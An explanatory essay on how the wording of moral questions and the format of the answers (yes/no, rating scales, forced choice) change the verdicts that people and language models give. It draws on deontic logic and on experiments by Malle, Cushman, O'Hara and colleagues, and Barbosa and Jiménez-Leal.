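# How judgment terms and response formats change moral answers from people and language models

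## The parts of a moral question and its answer

Psychologists who study moral judgment usually ask people to read vignettes, short stories about an act or a dilemma, and answer a question after each one. Computer scientists now give many of the same vignettes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare the models' answers with people's. The questions vary more than the common label "moral judgment" suggests. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviewed the psychological work and found that researchers ask how bad a behaviour is, whether it is wrong, whether it is permissible, appropriate or forbidden, whether the person should do it, and how much blame the person deserves. Some questions call for a yes or no, others for a number on a scale. Changing the judgment term or the response format can change the answer, and it is often unclear what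 that change means.

### One vignette, four questions

The best-known vignette in the field is the trolley dilemma. Here is one version:

> A runaway trolley is heading for five workers who cannot get off the track. Dana is standing beside a switch. If she throws it, the trolley will turn onto a side track and kill the one worker there. If she leaves it alone, the five will die.

A researcher could follow it with any of these:

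1. Is it wrong for Dana to throw the switch? Answer yes or no.
2. Is it permissible for Dana to throw the switch? Answer with a number from 1 (not at all permissible) to 7 (completely permissible).
3. Which should Dana do? A: throw the switch. B: leave the switch alone. Answer A or B.
4. What should Dana do? Answer in your own words.

Someone who thinks Dana is free to throw the switch but would do better to leave it could answer "no", 7 and B without an obvious contradiction. Each of the four is a question form, a way of asking with every part specified.

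All four use the same vignette. Retelling the story from Dana's point of view would change the vignette, which would be a separate experiment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) separately varies the narration and the way of requesting a verdict, while holding the underlying conflict constant.

The judgment term is the moral word in the question, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "should". Polarity is whether "yes" favours the act or opposes it. A yes to "Is it wrong?" opposes throwing the switch and a yes to "Is it permissible?" favours it, so a researcher who swaps one word for the other changes both the judgment term and the polarity. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) came closer to changing polarity alone by asking models "Do you APPROVE" a course of action and "Do you OPPOSE" it in separate requests, with every other character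 of the prompt identical.

The response format is the form that the answer must take. Question 1 is yes/no. Question 2 is a rating scale, and the words at its ends are scale anchors. Some researchers label only the ends, but *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a seven-point scale with words at every point, from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". Question 3 is a forced choice, in which the respondent must pick a listed option and cannot abstain. A forced choice can also compare two vignettes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used a prompt with two situations that people might think wrong, and the model had to answer which was morally worse with only a number. The answer ranks the two situations but gives no verdict on either. Question 4 takes free text, which a person or another model must then assign to a verdict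 category.

A yes/no answer, as Huang points out, combines the verdict with the word "yes" or "no" and with that word's position in the prompt. A "yes" to question 1 might mean that the respondent condemns the act, but it might also come from a tendency to choose the word "yes" or whichever option comes first. A researcher can change the order or labels of the options, for example by printing "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or by calling the two courses 1 and 2 instead of A and B. These changes should not affect the answer of a respondent with a settled view of Dana.

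Another part is the scoring rule, which respondents never see. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), models answered a moral questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 6, once with 1 as the low end and once with 1 as the high end. To make the two runs comparable, the scoring rule subtracts each answer from the reversed run from 7, so that a 2 becomes a 5. Scoring rules also determine how to count a 4 on a seven-point scale, which neither accepts nor condemns, and a reply that doesn't answer the question. Huang left refusals out of the scores. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had models predict how particular people would answer political surveys and counted invalid replies as incorrect. Both choices are defensible, but they can produce different percentages from the same replies.

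### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Suppose that after question 1 the model gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" a probability of 0.3. A researcher can use sampling, which means the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. She will see "No" in about seven runs out of ten. Alternatively, she can record the 0.7 directly.

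Temperature, written T, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′(No) = p(No)^(1/T) / [p(No)^(1/T) + p(Yes)^(1/T)]

At T = 1, the 0.7 stays 0.7. At T = 0.2, which *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* used to get stable judgments, it becomes about 0.99. The formula is undefined at T = 0, where the software by convention always picks the most likely token. Some of the stability comes from the low temperature rather than from a strong preference in the model. At temperature 0, a model that gives "No" a probability of 0.51 answers "No" every time, as does a model that gives it 0.99.

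Researchers cannot make some of these choices when they use reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. Huang ran all of his 1.35 million calls at temperature 1 and notes that the interfaces of such models reject other values. The thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's user forum reproduces the error message someone received after requesting a temperature of 0.2. Another thread there, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes a message that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1.

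Reading a model's answer from its probabilities is the older method. Early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that researchers could not interpret the text they produced, so researchers ranked the listed options by probability instead, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains. Later models do write usable answers, but these can differ from the answers the probabilities give. If the reply opens with "My answer is", the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the first position are a poor guide to the letter at the end. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most likely first option with the written answer on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the two differed in 51.4% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from 2023. That figure is out of date, but researchers still have to choose how to read the answer, and that choice is as much a part of the scoring rule as the arithmetic is.

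The same prompt can also get different answers on different runs. Above temperature 0, the model samples its answer randomly, and a reasoning model also samples the reasoning that comes first. Commercial services vary even at temperature 0, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is, and a different batch size can change the order of additions. When "Yes" and "No" are almost equally likely, the resulting rounding difference could change the answer.

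Repeating a prompt many times averages out this noise but not the effect of the wording. Huang had models rate the same dilemmas under many equivalent question forms, several times each. Even at temperature 1, 40% of the repeated combinations of dilemma and form returned the same answer every time. In the median model configuration, noise between repeats made up only about a tenth of the variance across forms. So running question 1 a thousand times gives a very good estimate of its answer but may not help estimate the answer to question 2.

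### Three kinds of change

Suppose a group of people answers question 2 with a mean rating of 5.8. The researcher replaces "permissible" with "acceptable", and a similar group gives a mean of 5.1. The answers are more severe but still on the accepting side of the midpoint, which is 4. If the other vignettes in the study also keep their order and stay on the same side of the midpoint, this is a level shift. If the mean had instead fallen by the same amount from 4.4 to 3.7, it would be a verdict reversal, because the group would have gone from accepting the act to condemning it. Whether a change produces a level shift or a verdict reversal depends a good deal on how close the vignette's original mean was to the midpoint.

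Changing the form of a question can also change which facts of the vignette matter, even if the mean rating stays the same. A researcher could write a second version of the story in which the worker on the side track jumps clear and nobody dies. One group would rate how wrong Dana's act was in both versions, and another would rate how much blame she deserves. If only the blame ratings drop when nobody dies, the outcome matters for blame but not for wrongness. Malle's framework gives some reason to expect this. In this framework, people judge wrongness mainly by the action and the agent's mental states, but for blame they also consider the outcome, what caused it and whether the agent could have prevented it. The original story alone wouldn't reveal this difference, because the two groups might give the same average for different reasons.

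Four statistics recur in this literature:

- The flip rate is the share of vignettes whose verdict category changes when the question form changes.
- A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together.
- Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance alone would produce: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance.
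- Eta-squared is the share of the total variation in the answers that goes with one factor, such as the judgment term, so that 0.02 means 2%.

These measures can give quite different impressions of the same data. A correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift in ratings. If one question form makes every rating two points harsher, r is still 1. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high when verdicts are lopsided. Suppose a model condemns 18 of 20 acts under each of two question forms and gives the same verdict both times on 18 of the 20. The flip rate is only 10%, but with that many condemnations the answers would match on 82% of vignettes by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Eta-squared can be tiny even where a verdict reverses, because in a study whose vignettes range from bad manners to killing, differences between vignettes make up most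 of the total variation.

Ahnert and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that handles more than two sets of answers, to measure how consistently models answered when the options were reversed or relabeled. For the largest models in the study, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers read first-token probabilities and 0.76 when the model first answered freely and then classified its own text. Only the method of getting an answer differed between the two cases, though the models were making predictions about political surveys, not giving moral verdicts.

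### A different question or a disturbed answer

An answer can change with the form of the question for two reasons. The two versions may differ in meaning, in which case both answers can be correct. Or they may mean the same thing, but the instrument (survey researchers' term for the questionnaire together with its formats, labels and scoring) affects the answer. In that case, at least one answer misrepresents the respondent's view.

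Printing "no or yes" in place of "yes or no" does not change the meaning of question 1, so any resulting change in the answers is an effect of the response format. Replacing "wrong" with "blameworthy" plausibly changes the question itself. Many of the interesting cases fall between these two. Malle reports a trolley experiment in which 65% of one group called switching permissible and 49% of another called it wrong. If the two words were exact opposites, about 35% of the second group would have called it wrong. The difference may arise because "wrong" does not mean "not permissible", but the second group also read about a decision that the agent had already made, and we cannot tell from the two percentages how much that contributed.

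Even approving and opposing may not be exact opposites, because a respondent with no view either way can honestly answer "no" to both. Huang treats them as opposites but states that this is an assumption, since yes/no data cannot fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency.

Respondents also reinterpret questions that do not fit the story. Malle discusses a study whose participants rated events, some of them accidents, on a scale from "permissible" to "forbidden". It is hard to know what a forbidden accident would be, and he suspects that many participants used the scale to rate blame instead. If so, they answered a question the researchers had not meant to ask. A model's odd answer could also come from reinterpreting the question, or it could come from a bias toward a particular word or answer position, and a single reply is not enough to tell which. According to *Do large language models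 rank moral values?*, it is still unsettled whether wording and order affect models more than people.

How to treat the data depends on which of the two explanations applies. If two forms of a question have the same meaning, averaging the answers cancels part of the effect of the form. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* does this by taking the midpoint of the forward and reversed scales. Malle observes that researchers who collect several kinds of moral judgment, such as wrongness and blame, often average the ratings too. But if the terms have different meanings, the average doesn't measure either judgment.

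## What wrong, forbidden, permissible and blameworthy mean

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, defines "forbidden" and "permissible" exactly, but researchers have to work out what "wrong" and "blameworthy" mean from how people use them. The logical definitions are a good place to start because they establish what each answer would commit a respondent to if everyone used the terms as defined.

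### The logical scheme

Deontic logic takes one notion as basic, usually "obligatory", and defines the others from it. Let p stand for "Dana throws the switch" and ¬p for "Dana does not throw the switch", and write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". Then:

- p is forbidden when O(¬p): Dana has an obligation not to throw the switch.
- p is permissible when ¬O(¬p): she has no obligation not to throw it.
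- p is omissible when ¬O(p): she has no obligation to throw it.
- p is optional when ¬O(p) and ¬O(¬p): she has no obligation either way.

"Forbidden" means "not permissible", and "required", like "obligatory", means "not permissible to omit". Every act belongs to exactly one of three categories: required, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of these definitions in European thought as far back as the medieval philosopher William of Ockham.

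"Permissible" covers required acts as well as optional ones, which can sound odd in conversation. If a lifeguard asks whether she may rescue a drowning child, "Yes, that's permissible" is true in the scheme, but it suggests that she may also do nothing. Someone who thinks that Dana must throw the switch might hesitate to call the act permissible for the same reason.

The three categories stay separate only because the scheme assumes that obligations never conflict, or in symbols ¬(O(p) and O(¬p)). Without that assumption, the same act could be both required and forbidden.

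### How ordinary usage departs from it

"Forbidden" suggests a rule and somebody with the authority to make it, and explicit rules can leave gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website that stores people's search data, which the law may have neither permitted nor prohibited before any legislature considered it. A respondent thinking of explicit rules could answer "no" to both "Is it forbidden?" and "Is it permitted?", although those answers contradict each other in the logical scheme. Malle cites survey research in which ordinary people did not treat "not forbidden" and "permissible" as equivalent.

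"Permissible" can also be taken to mean "legal". Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, found that an act's stated legal status affected ratings of how impermissible it was more than ratings on other terms. "Acceptable" and "appropriate" can refer to manners. Many people would call wearing a swimsuit to a funeral inappropriate but not immoral. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, mention this as one problem with "appropriate", though not their main concern.

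"Wrong" comes in degrees, since stealing someone's savings is a more serious wrong than stealing a pen. The logician's "forbidden" has no degrees. Malle used a billion-word collection of American English to compare phrases of degree, such as "how bad" and "pretty bad", with categorical uses. Phrases of degree were 216 times as common as categorical uses for "bad", but only 0.2 to 1.5 times as common for "permissible" and similar terms. He adds that people often treat wrongness as all-or-nothing too, though less so than permissibility. On a scale from "not at all permissible" to "completely permissible", people must therefore rate by degree something that many speakers treat as a yes or no.

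"Should" and "ought" are often weaker than "must". "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend" is sensible advice. It would be a contradiction if "ought" meant "obligatory", because "you can skip" means that attending is not obligatory. Yet logicians and moral philosophers have long read O(p), the notation for "it is obligatory that p", as "it ought to be that p", a practice that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls dubious. "Should Dana throw the switch?" could mean "Must she?" or "Would it be better if she did?" Someone who thinks that throwing it is optional could answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

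"Blameworthy" mainly describes the person. "How much blame does Dana deserve for what happened?" sounds natural, but "How wrong was what happened?" does not. Malle searched the same collection for the second question and found no examples.

### Hard cases

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a harmful drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. A philosopher might say that she did something wrong but has an excuse, so she isn't blameworthy. If the label was correct and the nurse didn't read it, she could and should have prevented the harm, and in Malle's account the blame may be substantial. It is harder to say whether her act was wrong. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong", Malle found only one that arguably referred to unintentional behaviour. Some respondents who answer "no" to "Was it wrong?" may mean only that the nurse didn't cause the harm on purpose.

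Unlike an excuse, a justification applies to the act. Malle's example is a father who hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. He has done nothing wrong, so he needs no excuse. An act can also break a general prohibition without being wrong in a particular case. A driver who crosses a red light to let an ambulance through has done something forbidden, but few people would call it wrong.

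People can also think an act wrong when the law permits it. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal give the example of cheating on a spouse, which the law doesn't punish in most Western societies. Someone who thinks it wrong could answer "yes" to both "Is it permitted?" and "Is it wrong?". Logicians can avoid the problem by naming the set of rules, so that O(p) becomes "according to the law, p is obligatory". A questionnaire can do much the same by asking whether the act is "morally permissible", as long as respondents notice the word "morally".

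Heroic acts show how little "permissible" tells us about an act's value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) describes how the philosopher J. O. Urmson revived interest in such acts in 1958 with cases such as a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. Philosophers call these acts supererogatory, meaning that they are good but go beyond duty. The soldier's act is neither required nor forbidden, but the same is true of scratching one's ear, and a respondent could give both the highest rating on a permissibility scale. Luther and other Protestant reformers denied that any act is supererogatory. They held that even martyrdom was strictly obligatory, so a respondent who agreed with them might classify the soldier's act as required.

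Suppose a couple have finished dinner but stay at their table for another hour while other people wait for a seat. They are within their rights, but they are being inconsiderate. Some philosophers have proposed a category, the suberogatory, for acts that are bad but permitted. One objection is that the convincing examples are trivial, because a moral code will normally prohibit anything really vicious. Ingratitude is a disputed case. Hobbes considered gratitude a duty, whereas some philosophers now treat ingratitude as bad but permitted. Two respondents could disapprove of it equally and still disagree about whether it is permissible.

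Finally, a respondent may think it wrong for Dana to throw the switch and also wrong for her to leave it alone. If "wrong" means "forbidden", the logical scheme rules this out, because Dana would have an obligation to throw the switch and an obligation not to. However, Kahane and Shackel point out in a preprint of their article *Methodological Issues in the Scientific Study of Moral Judgement* that some philosophers believe in moral tragedies, in which the same act is both required and forbidden. The respondent might also mean something weaker, for example that Dana will have reason for regret whatever she does. A researcher who asks about only one of the two options won't find out that the respondent thinks both are wrong.

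### Malle's four kinds of judgment

Malle sorts the questions by the psychological judgment that they call for. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of judgment | Typical question | What it is about | Information people use | Main social use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How bad is it? | Anything | Behaviour and outcome | Noticing violations and prompting a search for more information |
| Norm judgment | Is it permissible? Is it forbidden? Should she do it? | An intentional act that nobody has performed yet | The action | Teaching, persuading and affirming norms |
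| Wrongness judgment | Was it morally wrong? | An intentional act that someone has performed | The action and the agent's mental states | Declaring that someone has violated a norm |
| Blame judgment | How much blame does she deserve? | A person's intentional act, or unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, causes, intention, mental states and preventability | Criticising people and regulating their future behaviour |

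Malle treats "forbidden" and "permissible" as the same kind of judgment, even though they are logical opposites. Much philosophical writing uses "forbidden" and "wrong" almost as synonyms, but he separates them, partly because people usually ask whether an act is forbidden before it is done and whether it was wrong afterwards.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which one judgment changed and another did not. As Malle reports, Linke (2012) asked people to judge a theft of clothing worth $1,000 and varied whether the thief was the respondent's mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Ratings of how bad the theft was depended on how close the thief was to the respondent, but ratings of how morally wrong it was did not. People also give different reasons for different judgments. In the trolley experiment that compared "permissible" with "wrong", participants mostly cited good or bad consequences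 to explain their judgments of permissibility. Their explanations of wrongness judgments relied less on consequences and more on norms and on what the agent had in mind.

The distinction between norm judgments and wrongness judgments is the least well supported part of the scheme. Malle describes the evidence for it as initial, and he reviews several experiments in which people gave very similar ratings whether the question used "wrong", "forbidden", "impermissible" or another such term. He suggests that these studies hid the difference because they asked about acts already performed and used rating scales for every term. This is plausible, but testing it would take an experiment that varied both the response format and whether the act had already been performed, and in 2021 he was still calling for one. The case for treating blame separately is stronger. For example, Cushman found in his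 experiments that blame depends more on outcomes than wrongness or permissibility does.

### Why "appropriate" is not one question

Kahane and Shackel were writing about brain-imaging studies by Joshua Greene and colleagues, in which participants read dilemmas and answered whether an act was "appropriate". In the footbridge dilemma, for example, the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a stranger onto the track. Researchers described a "yes" as a utilitarian judgment. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, and on a simple reading it requires pushing the stranger.

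Kahane and Shackel argue that a "yes" does not show that a judgment is utilitarian. Someone who calls pushing appropriate seems to mean that it is permissible, but she may or may not think it is also required. A utilitarian would say that pushing is required and refraining is forbidden. On some non-utilitarian theories, people may do whatever produces the most wellbeing but may also decline to. Someone who holds such a theory would also answer "yes", and the researcher would count the two as agreeing, even though they disagree about whether the bystander may refrain.

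They consider "Would you do it?" a worse question because it asks for a prediction. A squeamish person may believe that pushing is right but that she couldn't bring herself to do it. They cite a study by Borg and colleagues (2006) that used both wordings. For dilemmas like the footbridge, respondents judged the act wrong in 69% of answers, which suggests that they considered it permissible in the other 31%. They said they would do it in only 8%. Squeamishness could explain the gap, but so could a belief that pushing is permissible but not required.

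Ordinary respondents may not draw these distinctions and may instead hear every version as "Is it all right?". Kahane and Shackel accept that this is an empirical question, and that people may almost always hear "would" as "is it permissible". The figures from Borg and colleagues are evidence against this reading of "would", but they don't show how people hear "appropriate". Even if everyone hears "appropriate" as "permissible", their answers don't distinguish people who think the act is required from people who think it is optional.

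Kahane and Shackel recommend using explicitly moral terms and suggest asking about both courses of action. They also mention a study by Hauser and colleagues (2007) that used a scale from forbidden through permissible to obligatory, so respondents could choose any of the three answers to a single question.

### One set of views, several results

How much this matters depends on how many people consider the act optional. Suppose that 30% of a population think Dana is required to throw the switch, 40% think it is optional and 30% think it is forbidden. Assume for now that everyone uses the terms as the logical scheme does, and that "should" means "must" and "wrong" means "forbidden". Researchers then ask the same people several questions:

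| Question | Who answers "yes" or chooses to throw | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible to throw the switch? | Those who think it required or optional | 70% |
| Should Dana throw the switch? | Those who think it required | 30% |
| Is it wrong to throw the switch? | Those who think it forbidden | 30% |
| Which should Dana do, throw the switch or leave it alone? | Those who think it required, and some of those who think it optional | 30% to 70% |

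One research team could report that a large majority accepts throwing the switch, and another that a large majority denies that Dana should throw it, without anyone having changed their mind. People who think throwing it is optional would answer "yes" to "permissible" and "no" to "should" without contradicting themselves.

The forced choice is the hardest result to interpret, because people who think throwing the switch is optional have no answer that expresses their view. If a fraction q of them choose to throw it, the total share choosing to throw is 30% + 40% × q, which ranges from 30% to 70%. If they choose at random, the total is about 50%, which looks like an evenly divided population. Small, morally irrelevant influences, such as which option comes first, could change q substantially.

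The "should" figure depends on the assumption about "must". If the people who think the act is optional take "should" to mean "would it be better?", any number of them could answer "yes", and the share could again be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

The same problem arises when people and a language model get different forms of the question. Suppose 70% of people answer "yes" to the permissibility question, while a model that treats the act as optional gets the forced choice and always picks leaving the switch alone. The model would appear to disagree with the majority, although 40% of the population also consider the act optional.

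The example also assumes that each person's view stays fixed, but real people's views may be less stable. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, lay people's ethical preferences depend on how researchers elicit them, and many past findings about "moral judgment" should probably be read as findings about one task and one way of presenting it.

Asking about both courses, as Kahane and Shackel suggest, recovers much of the missing information. In the example, 70% would also say that leaving the switch alone is permissible. The two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of people must consider both courses permissible. If the same people answer both questions, the researcher can count each group directly. Those who permit only throwing the switch think throwing it is required, and those who permit only leaving it alone think throwing it is forbidden.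 Anyone who permits neither holds a position that the logical scheme rules out.

We can roughly repeat this calculation for real respondents using Malle's figures. In the trolley experiment, 49% of participants who read that the agent had switched called the decision wrong, as did 15% of those who read that the agent had not. If the two groups had similar views, at least 100 − 49 − 15 = 36% of people would call neither decision wrong. If "wrong" also means "forbidden" to them, at least 36% consider switching optional, which is close to the 40% in the example.

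## Changing the judgment term in experiments with people

Psychologists have run several experiments that keep the vignettes the same and change the judgment term, to measure how much differences in the terms' meanings affect people's answers. They disagree about whether the terms are interchangeable, partly because some compared the average severity of answers while others examined which facts of the story the answers depended on.

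### Four adjectives

O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, analysed answers from 740 adults in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone read 15 vignettes about morally ambiguous acts and, after each one, rated their agreement with a disapproving statement, such as "turning the train was wrong". The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) through 5 (neither agree nor disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The adjective was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and half of the participants saw "morally" in front of it. Each participant saw the same wording for all 15 vignettes.

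The vignettes came in six groups. Three vignettes were trolley dilemmas, and three described taboo acts without an obvious victim: incest between siblings, cannibalism and sex with an animal. Another three were about a drunk driver who ignores a stoplight and either kills a pedestrian, misses one or meets nobody. The remaining groups had two vignettes each, on deceit, sloppy eating and "harm versus offense", which paired taking money from a lost wallet with having sex in public.

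The adjectives made a statistically reliable difference across the whole set and in two of the six groups:

| Vignettes | Wrong | Inappropriate | Forbidden | Blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 5.81 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.45 |
| Victimless acts | 6.17 | 6.31 | 6.17 | 5.60 |
| Sloppy eating | 4.00 | 4.10 | 3.41 | 3.42 |

Across all 15 vignettes, the largest gap between two adjectives was 0.36 on a scale that spans 8 points. The choice of adjective explained about 2% of the variation (eta-squared = .019). The order of the vignettes could matter much more. People who read the side-track version (Dana's dilemma) first gave the trolley dilemmas a mean rating of 3.73, while those who read it last gave them 4.90.

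The means for victimless acts were above the midpoint with every adjective, and those for sloppy eating were below it. Changing the adjective therefore produced a level shift, making the answers more or less severe without reversing the group's verdict. The effect of the adjective did not vary significantly across the full set of vignettes, so it could be chance that "forbidden" looks milder than "wrong" in the table for table manners but not for incest. A small, roughly uniform shift is the simplest description of the data.

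The word "morally" had a stronger effect in one case. People who read about sloppy eating in public gave a mean rating of 5.52 without "morally" and 4.44 with it, which put the two groups on opposite sides of the midpoint. O'Hara and colleagues write that the wording effects for victimless and disgusting acts did not cross the midpoint, but that is true only of the adjectives. The two groups were probably answering different questions, because "wrong" and "inappropriate" can refer to manners as well as morals, and "morally" excludes manners.

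Group means can also hide reversals by individuals. The mean for victimless acts was 0.57 points lower with "blameworthy" than with "wrong". This difference could arise if everyone answered about half a point lower, or if about 7% of people went from strongly agreeing to strongly disagreeing, a drop of 8 points (0.57 / 8 ≈ 0.07), and the rest gave the same answer. Each participant answered with only one adjective, so the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

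One result suggests that "blameworthy" works differently. People usually condemn pushing a man off a footbridge more than diverting a trolley, and they mostly did so here whichever adjective they rated. But among those who read the side-track dilemma first and rated plain "blameworthy", ratings of the trolley vignettes did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, because that group had fewer than 40 people and the result depends on a particular combination of adjective, adverb and order.

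O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different terms. This is reasonable for comparisons of average severity among the four terms they tested. They did not test "should" or "permissible", and they suggest further work on judgments of whether an act should be done or would be best.

### Legal status and "should"

A participant who sees only "forbidden" has little reason to think about how it differs from "wrong". Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal therefore had every participant answer with every term. This design could instead exaggerate the differences between terms, because people who get several similar questions about one act may assume that the researchers want different answers. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal also write that O'Hara and colleagues gave each person a random term for each dilemma, but O'Hara and colleagues state that each person's term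 stayed the same.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal analysed answers from 660 people. Each read three versions of a story in which someone could commit a smaller wrong to prevent a larger harm. In one version the act was legal, in another it carried a four-year prison sentence, and the third did not mention the law. Participants rated whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible and unacceptable, whether the agent should do it and whether it was the best action. On every seven-point scale, a higher score meant stronger condemnation. The abstract mentions seven terms, but the methods list only these six. The article also gives the number of dilemmas as three, five and 15 in different places, probably because there were five stories with three versions each, and each participant read all three versions of one story.

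Overall, the mean was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the story did not mention the law and 4.37 when the act was illegal. Legal status affected all six terms, although Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal had predicted that it would affect "impermissible" but not "wrong". Eta-squared was about twice as large for "impermissible" (.031) as for the other terms (.015 to .018). But eta-squared grows roughly with the square of the difference between means, so if the ratings were equally spread out for each term, legal status moved the "impermissible" mean only about 1.3 to 1.45 times as far as the others.

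There are two reasons to be cautious even about this. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal recruited 1,397 people and dropped more than half of them for failing to take the stated legal status into account. Those who remained were probably the most responsive to it. Also, the extra effect on "impermissible" was not significant when the researchers analysed the data by dilemma instead of by participant, so it may not hold for other stories.

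Participants gave significantly harsher answers when the question used "should" or "best action" than when it used any of the other terms. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these two terms draw attention to the utilitarian side of the act, the harm it prevents. Other research has found that people see utilitarians as cold and calculating, so participants may have condemned the act more strongly to protect their reputations. But the participants were anonymous, and the researchers did not vary whether anyone would see the answers. It is also unclear why calling the same act "acceptable" would not carry the same reputational risk.

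A simpler explanation is that some participants considered the act optional, so they could score 1 on "impermissible" and 4 on "should". If a fifth of participants did that and the rest gave the same score on both, the "should" mean would be 0.6 points higher. Judgments of the "best action" can also differ from judgments of permissibility, because a permissible act may still be the second-best choice.

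Research without sacrificial dilemmas supports this explanation. *Within your rights* (Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya) describes a study by Dahl and colleagues (2020) about people deciding whether to help someone. When helping demanded a lot of the helper and did little good, or when the two people had no relationship, 48% of participants answered that the person should not help but that helping would be okay. One example was a person on crutches helping someone who had fallen over. Participants had no reason to fear looking like cold utilitarians, but they still distinguished "should" from "okay".

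An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by also asking whether the agent should refrain. People who think the act is optional would probably be reluctant to agree with that too, whereas people protecting their reputations would probably agree readily. The experiment would have to control for whether each term favours or opposes the act. In Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's study, "should" and "best action" favour the act and the other four terms oppose it. Participants who hesitated to agree strongly with any claim would therefore have looked lenient on "wrong" and harsh on "should".

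### Intention and outcome

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested directly whether judgments made with different terms depend on different facts of a story. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. Cushman varied whether Jenny believed the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted to burn it and whether it got burned. This gave eight versions, and he varied seven other stories in the same way.

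Cushman asked a different group of 160 people each question. Every participant read all eight stories, each in a different version, and so never saw the same story with two outcomes. The questions used seven-point scales:

- How wrong was the agent's behaviour?
- Was the behaviour permissible (1) or forbidden (7)?
- How much blame does the agent deserve?
- How much should the agent be punished?

He then calculated how much of the variation between versions of the same story went with each fact:

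| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissible or forbidden | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Jenny's beliefs mattered most for every question. The outcome substantially affected answers about blame and punishment but hardly affected those about wrongness and permissibility. The 2017 article by Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal reverses this result. In their summary, blame and punishment depend more on the agent's mental states, while wrongness and permissibility depend more on the harm caused.

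These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2% from O'Hara and colleagues. Cushman analysed the average rating of each version of each story, which removes much of the disagreement between individuals. He also used stories designed to differ greatly in belief, desire and outcome.

Wrongness and blame ratings did not differ significantly when averaged over all the versions. The largest gap appeared when Jenny wanted to burn her partner and believed she would, but the partner let go in time. People rated her behaviour as very wrong but gave her less blame. When she burned her partner's hand by accident, the outcome raised blame more than wrongness. These differences have opposite signs and partly cancel out in the overall mean, so a researcher who compared only the overall means might have concluded that the terms were interchangeable.

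The outcome mattered almost as much for punishment as for blame. "Blame" can simply mean "cause", as when people blame a cancelled picnic on the rain, and participants who read it that way would not be making a moral judgment. "Punishment" doesn't have this second meaning, so the punishment result suggests that the outcome affected moral judgments too.

In a further experiment, someone always got hurt. Either Jenny burned her partner, or the partner let go of her piece of metal, picked up a different piece and got burned by it. What caused the injury accounted for 56% of the variation in blame but only 6% of the variation in wrongness. People also blamed a would-be attacker more when the victim escaped unharmed than when the victim got hurt in some other way.

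Cushman found the same pattern for punishment in a story about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, falsely believing they will kill him. When the rival was unharmed, 19.5% of participants gave the runner no prison time, compared with 34.5% when the rival happened to die from hazelnuts already in the salad. In a second sample, the figures were 16% and 45%. Cushman proposes that people separately assess who caused the harm and what the agent had in mind. When somebody or something else caused the harm, the causal assessment can prevent them from considering a bad intention. He used only one pair of stories for the punishment result, so this explanation needs more support than the basic difference between the terms does.

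### When people compare two outcomes

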